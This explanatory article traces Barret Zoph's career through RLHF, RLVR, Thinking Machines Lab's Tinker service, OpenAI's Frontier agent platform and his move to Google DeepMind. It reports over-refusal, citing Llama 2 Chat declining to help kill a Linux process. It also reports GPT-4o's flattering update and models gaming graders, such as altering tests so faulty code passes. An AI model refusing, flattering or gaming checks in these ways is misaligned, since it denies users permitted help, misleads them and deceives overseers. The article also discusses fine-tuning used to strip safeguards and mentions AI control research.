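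In a lecture at a machine-learning conference the same year, Schulman listed three sources of error. The reward model cannot represent people's preferences perfectly, it overfits the limited comparisons it learned from, and the language model is trained too hard against it. The KL penalty directly addresses only the third. To check for overfitting, Anthropic researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and used one for RL and the other only for testing. If the two models' scores diverge, the language model has begun to exploit quirks of one half of the data. This check would miss a bias that all the raters share, because it would appear in both halves.

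### Refusals and written rules

The best-known complaint about RLHF in 2023 was that it made models refuse harmless requests. When a user asked Meta's Llama 2 Chat how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), the model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". This probably happens because a reward model can learn to favour refusal whenever a word such as "kill" appears, if refusals win most comparisons in which the prompt contains that word.

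Lambert thinks people blamed the algorithm too much, because developers were overly cautious at the time and safety was one of the things they could reliably steer with RLHF. Researchers have since built tests such as XSTest, which measures refusals of safe prompts that look dangerous, and the complaint faded quickly. Developers kept using RLHF while refusals declined, which supports Lambert's reading. A natural remedy is to include many harmless prompts with alarming words among the comparisons, so that the reward model has to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones.

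In May 2024, while Zoph was running post-training, OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Interconnects welcomed it in *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* because readers could now distinguish intended behaviour from side effects of training. Without such a document, an outsider who sees a strange refusal cannot tell whether the developer intended it. Written rules can also give raters a common standard, which should reduce disagreement between them.

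Schulman's profile at Stanford HAI lists better written specifications of model behaviour among his research interests. Its examples are the Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. The profile also lists scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise work they could not easily judge unaided. Zoph has published no comparable statement on specifications, and the Model Spec is a company document, so it would be wrong to treat its rules as his.

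### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, three months after the seminar, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o agree with almost anything users said, providing an unusually clear test of these ideas. When one user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", its reply described this as "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update on 28 April and published an explanation in May.

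As Lambert summarises that explanation, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and during RL this reward outweighed the main ones. Lambert guesses that RL always improves whichever objective is easiest to improve. The new version did well on standard tests, and users who tried it preferred it to the old one. Expert testers reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released it.

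The episode confirms that over-optimisation can reach a product with a very large audience, but the usual account does not fully explain it. In the 2023 experiment, the stand-in's score represented what people wanted, and the problem was that reward models failed to match it. In this case, users in the trial preferred the flattering version, so a larger reward model would have predicted their ratings more accurately and might have made the flattery worse. The better remedy is to give less weight to momentary approval and to test directly for behaviour that users enjoy but that may harm them. A written rule against flattery would not be enough without such a test.

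Zoph had announced his departure seven months before the update. The update changed a model he had helped launch, but the people at OpenAI in 2025 were responsible for adding the new signal and overruling the testers' doubts.

### Rewards that a program can check

The field was already moving away from relying entirely on human ratings. Eight days before the seminar, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. Schulman had discussed training models on longer tasks in a May 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*.

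Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, argued in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* that RLHF and RLVR are both policy gradient methods and that the difference between them is the data. Zoph and Le's 2016 controller also learned by policy gradient, and its reward, like RLVR's, was checkable because it came from each network's measured accuracy. In that sense, RLVR is closer to Zoph's first work at Google than to the RLHF behind ChatGPT.

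If a model tries a maths problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for each success, the average reward is 0.25. The update then raises the probability of the two correct attempts with a weight of 0.75 each and lowers the probability of the six failed attempts with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

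Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which gives an idea of how much room there is for improvement. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* calculates it from n recorded attempts, c of them correct, as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 30 percent but pass@5 is 92 percent. In such a case, RL can gain a lot just by making the model do reliably what it already does occasionally.

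The non-profit Allen Institute for AI applied RLVR to an open model with 405 billion parameters and found that scores on a mathematics test improved more than they had for the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models (Ai2, 2025). According to RLHF Book, at least one open recipe has dropped the KL penalty. This makes sense when the checker is reliable, because there is no learned reward model whose flaws could be exploited, and the model may have to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

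The InstructGPT recipe is a better guide to how ChatGPT began than to current practice. Interconnects describes training in 2022 and 2023 as a single sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and RL. By 2024, open recipes had replaced the reward model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, and had added a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Large-scale RL became the central part of training in 2025, and by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

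These results also bear on a dispute about how much post-training can do. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of 2023, a model learns its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training only selects a format and tone. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that year that DPO pleased human judges but lowered benchmark scores, which supported this view. In Ai2's later Tülu 3 recipe, however, DPO improved mathematics and coding as well as conversation. Lambert considers the hypothesis partly outgrown, which seems right, since a method that raises mathematics scores changes more than tone.

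Over-optimisation persists even with checkable rewards. Lambert reports that models trained at scale on such tasks now exploit the graders, test programs and tools instead of solving the problem. A coding model might alter a test so that faulty code passes. RLVR is also of little use where no program can check whether an answer is good, as with disputed political questions and much of what made the April 2025 update objectionable. For those, developers still depend on people's judgements or on models trained to imitate them.

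## Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI's enterprise business and Google DeepMind, 2024–2026

After OpenAI, Zoph helped found Thinking Machines Lab, which offers post-training as a service so that customers can decide how a model should behave. The company made its public debut on 18 February 2025. It had about 30 employees, with Murati as chief executive and Zoph as chief technology officer, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025).

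### Founding aims and safety commitments

Thinking Machines Lab said on its website that scientists' understanding of the most advanced AI systems lagged behind what those systems could do, that only the top laboratories knew how to train them, and that people still found them hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The lab promised to publish technical posts, papers and code frequently. It also wanted to build systems that work with people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". Axios contrasted this with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's new company, which had concentrated more narrowly on AI more powerful than humans. The difference is one of emphasis, since the lab also called model intelligence its "cornerstone" and said it was building models at the frontier in science and programming.

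The lab made three safety commitments. It would maintain "a high safety bar", which meant preventing misuse of its released models while leaving users as much freedom as possible. It would share best practices and recipes for building safe systems with the rest of the industry. It would also speed up outside alignment research by sharing code, datasets and model specs.

These are company statements, and the page has no named author. Zoph was one of the lab's most senior people at the time, so he presumably accepted them, but he may not have written any of them.

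The lab called its approach to safety empirical and iterative. It expected red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and monitoring after release to yield lessons that would apply to more capable systems. That expectation is reasonable for failures that people can recognise, but less convincing for work that they cannot easily judge.

### Tinker and low-rank adaptation

In October 2025 Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning language models whose weights are publicly available. The lab said it would give users "control over the algorithms and data" and handle the difficulties of training across many machines.

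The user writes a Python program that chooses a model, supplies the training data and calls a few basic operations on the lab's computers. The "sample" operation makes the model generate text, and "forward_backward" runs examples through the model and calculates how each trainable number should change. To train a model on maths with RLVR, for example, the program requests several attempts at each problem, checks the answers against criteria the user has chosen, and sends the attempts back weighted according to their rewards. The lab schedules the job, allocates the processors and recovers from hardware failures.

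Tinker leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The technique is low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of matrices, or grids of numbers. For each matrix W that the user wants to adapt, LoRA substitutes:

W′ = W + (α/R) · BA

If W has N rows and N columns, then B has N rows and R columns, and A has R rows and N columns. The rank, R, is usually far smaller than N, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Multiplying by A condenses N incoming numbers into R, and multiplying by B expands them back to N. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

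Full fine-tuning trains N² numbers per matrix, while LoRA trains 2NR. The table shows the difference for a matrix with N = 4,096, a typical size in a model with 8 billion parameters. The last column compares the number of multiplications in one training pass, which is 3N² for full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6NR for LoRA.

| Method | Numbers trained | Share of the full matrix | Computation per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
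| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | 67% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% | 67% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% | 79% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% | 100% |

Computation falls much less than the number of trained parameters, because the system still has to pass data forwards and errors backwards through W. Hu and colleagues cut GPT-3's trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, from 175 billion to roughly 17.5 million, but cut the memory needed by only a factor of three. The main benefit for Tinker is that many customers' training runs can share the same pool of processors, which lowers the cost.

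Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines Lab, tested what users lose by training so few numbers. In *LoRA Without Regret*, published two days before Tinker launched, he and his colleagues varied the rank from 1 to 512 on models from the Llama and Qwen families. On small to medium-sized instruction-tuning and reasoning datasets, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. It fell behind when the dataset contained more information than A and B could hold, and in some cases when each update used a large batch. It worked best when applied to every layer. Adapting only the attention layers (which relate tokens to one another), as Hu and colleagues had recommended, gave worse results even with the same number of trained values.

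For reinforcement learning on maths problems, rank 1 was enough. Schulman's explanation is that a policy gradient method learns only about one bit from each attempt, because the only feedback is a single reward at the end. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it had at most about 320,000 bits to learn. Even a rank-1 addition to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million trainable numbers. The estimate is rough but consistent with the experiments. Schulman notes that other kinds of RL could extract more from each attempt.

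### Customisation and misuse

Harmful training is probably just as efficient. If a few million numbers are enough to improve a model's mathematical reasoning, they may also be enough to weaken its refusals or teach it to deceive. Schulman and his colleagues did not test this. Tinker's basic operations are the same whatever the purpose of the training, so a user can reward dangerous answers with almost the same program that rewards correct ones.

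Tinker opened as a private beta with a waitlist, which allowed the lab to choose its users. It became generally available on 12 December 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reported, while Zoph was still chief technology officer. "Everybody can use Tinker now", the company wrote in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*. On the same day it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, which was the largest it had offered.

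Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, customers are responsible for their own training data and may use their tuned models only for lawful purposes. The lab may access the data to provide the service and comply with the law. It could therefore check for harmful datasets, though the right of access does not oblige it to. Customers may also download their tuned models and run them elsewhere. The lab then cannot monitor how those models are used, although it had singled out monitoring after release as one of the valuable safety methods.

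Tinker's selling point is that it removes the engineering work that makes large models hard to fine-tune, which also helps careless or malicious users. The best defence of Tinker is that its early models were already public, so someone determined to remove a Qwen model's safeguards could do so on rented hardware, and the lab could not prevent it. How much risk Tinker adds depends on whether people have been held back by a lack of skill or a lack of intention, and on how closely the lab monitors what they train.

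Redwood Research, one of Tinker's first users, studies AI control, or how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It used Tinker to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult tasks in this field. Few small research groups could easily run such an experiment on their own machines, so this is an example of the support the lab had promised for outside alignment research.

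### The first research post

Thinking Machines Lab's first research post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues, dealt with a problem that affects anyone who tests language models. A model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the most probable token, but its answers to the same prompt can still vary. The researchers asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

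The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds up to 1,240. In a language model, a difference like this can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Every later token builds on that choice, so the answers diverge.

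The researchers showed that the order varied mainly because the server handles different numbers of requests together. The software splits long sums differently for small and large batches, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics processor's thousands of simultaneous calculations finish unpredictably, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

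The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. On a smaller model, a test that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the researchers' improved version.

The work also helps with reinforcement learning. The software that generates a model's attempts often calculates slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it, so the model is in effect learning from a slightly different model's attempts. In one experiment, this mismatch made the reward collapse partway through training. Making the two calculations identical prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

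Horace He presented this as a contribution to reproducible science, but it is also useful for safety testing. A tester who sees a dangerous answer can reproduce it by running the same prompt again, which makes the failure easier to study. Repeatability does not make the model safer, and a small change in the prompt may still lead to a very different response.

### What the lab released, and its record on safety

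Thinking Machines Lab published four posts on its research blog, *Connectionism*, between 10 September and 27 October 2025. They covered reproducibility, LoRA, "modular manifolds" and on-policy distillation, in which a larger model assesses a small model's attempts and the small model learns from those assessments. The first post came almost seven months after the lab's launch. Zoph is not the named lead author of any of them.

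The lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, six months after Zoph left. Users can download its weights or fine-tune it on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes Inkling as a model for customisation rather than a challenger to OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. It also reports that the last phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the lab said Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today". The lab planned to release the weights of a smaller version after testing.

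Inkling makes the conflict between openness and control sharper than Tinker did. According to Willison, it has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. Yet under Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 15 July, anyone who downloads the lab's model weights agrees to its conditions of use. However the two documents interact legally, the lab has no practical way to take back a copy from someone who breaks the rules. It has kept more control over its proprietary models. The terms of a free research service let users send requests to these models but not download or fine-tune them.

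Of its three commitments, the lab has done the most to support outside research. It released the code for its reproducibility work, a library of post-training methods called the Tinker Cookbook, and later a complete model. It has done less to keep its promise to share recipes for safe systems, since the Cookbook covers post-training in general and the 2025 posts are mainly about training and running models efficiently and reliably. None of these releases is a model spec. The lab has written rules against misuse, but no one can tell from the rules alone how often people break them or what the lab does about it. This makes the commitment to prevent misuse the hardest of the three to judge, and it is probably the most important for a company that helps customers change how models behave.

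### Return to OpenAI

On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the lab had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would replace him, TechCrunch reported in *Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders*. The grounds for his departure remain disputed. According to Benzinga, a person familiar with the lab told Wired that Zoph had been accused of sharing confidential information with competitors. Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) reports that Murati told staff there had been "performance, conduct and trust issues", while Zoph says she dismissed him only after he had given notice. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026) that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the reported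 concerns about his ethics.

OpenAI announced within the hour that Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning. Simo said the hiring had been in progress for several weeks, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that Zoph would answer directly to her. Zoph wrote in a post, "Super excited to join the team!"

About a week later, The Information reported, citing an internal memo, that OpenAI had put Zoph in charge of selling its AI to businesses (relayed by Szkutak (2026) in *OpenAI is coming for those sweet enterprise dollars in 2026*). He did not return to post-training. The new job was commercially important because enterprise customers accounted for roughly 40 percent of OpenAI's business, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, expected that share to reach about half by the end of the year.

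### Frontier and the "AI co-workers" remark

Zoph's most substantial public remark in the role was about Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software and files instead of only answering questions. OpenAI launched it on 5 February 2026 for a limited group of customers. "What we're fundamentally doing is basically transitioning agents into true AI co-workers," Zoph said, as quoted in ChatAI's *OpenAI Launches Frontier, a New Platform to Deploy AI Agents Inside Enterprises*, a secondary account that gives his title as general manager of business-to-business. He may have said it on the launch press call, though Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* quotes Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, from that call but not Zoph.

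In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) also repeatedly called the agents "AI coworkers" and compared deploying them to hiring staff, who need training, feedback and limits on what they may do. Zoph was therefore repeating a product message, and readers can infer little from his remark about how much independence he personally thinks agents should have.

Frontier's main safety feature is that each agent has its own identity and explicit permissions. An agent that can read a company's invoices but cannot approve payments is unable to send money through the payment system, however badly it misunderstands an instruction. If the company gives it both permissions, the company has to rely on the model's judgement and on other checks. Separate identities should also make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible.

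The platform also includes tools for evaluating agents, so that managers can see what is working and agents can improve with feedback. These tools help catch ordinary mistakes, but over-optimisation is a risk here too. If a company counts only closed support tickets, an agent may close them without solving the problem. OpenAI also wanted agents to build up memories from past work. Because an agent that passed its tests in February might behave differently by June, companies would need to keep testing after deployment.

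OpenAI's evidence at launch was commercial. For example, it reported that agents had cut production-optimisation work at one manufacturer from six weeks to a day. It gave no figures on how often agents exceeded their instructions or how often the controls stopped them, so although the controls are sensibly designed, the announcement does not show how well they work.

### Google DeepMind

Field (2026) reported in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* that Zoph left OpenAI again in June, five months after his return. Axios wrote in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) that his departure "remains unexplained". Noam Shazeer, his co-author on *Switch Transformers*, had announced the week before that he was moving from Google DeepMind to OpenAI.

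On 26 August Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). Shopifreaks reported that he would work on reinforcement learning and post-training for Google's Gemini models. That would return him to the kind of work he had led at OpenAI until 2024 and give him more direct influence over model behaviour than he had in enterprise sales.

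His exact responsibilities are less clear. The Next Web noted in *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* that Google had not named his team or described his role. He arrived during a reorganisation in which Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive and some teams were moving into the rest of Google. The Next Web saw the appointment as an attempt to keep the research side together while the organisation turned towards products. That is a guess about Google's motives, and a post-training job on Gemini would fit the turn towards products just as well.
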